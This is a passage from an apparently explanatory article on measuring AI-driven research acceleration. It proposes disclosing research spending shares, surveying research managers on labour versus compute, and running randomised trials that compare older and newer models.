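- how research spending divides between staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and how each part is growing
- how much models contribute to research, for instance the share of technical advances that AI produces

The first two would give a value of r in which the inputs match. Anthropic has at least some of this information, because the redacted material includes estimates of its algorithmic progress. Publishing these figures could help competitors, as Anthropic fears, but a company could disclose growth rates and budget shares without revealing how any algorithm works.

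Measuring how easily labour can replace compute is harder. Laboratories could run the kind of randomised experiment that Ho and Whitfill proposed, using AI labour instead of human labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected little from either alone but a great deal from both together, a shortage of chips would probably stop the loop. The answers would be opinions, with the same weaknesses as other surveys, but they would be useful because the published estimates are inconclusive.

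To measure how research effort responds to capability, Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial that compares more and less capable models, rather than another comparison of AI with no AI. A laboratory could assign an older model to some teams and a newer one to others. If the models were one index point apart, the threshold would be a difference of only about 15 per cent in their effect on research effort, which would be hard to detect among a few dozen teams. If they were five points apart, the threshold would be about a twofold difference. Such a trial might also keep developers from holding back tasks, because nobody would have to work without AI.
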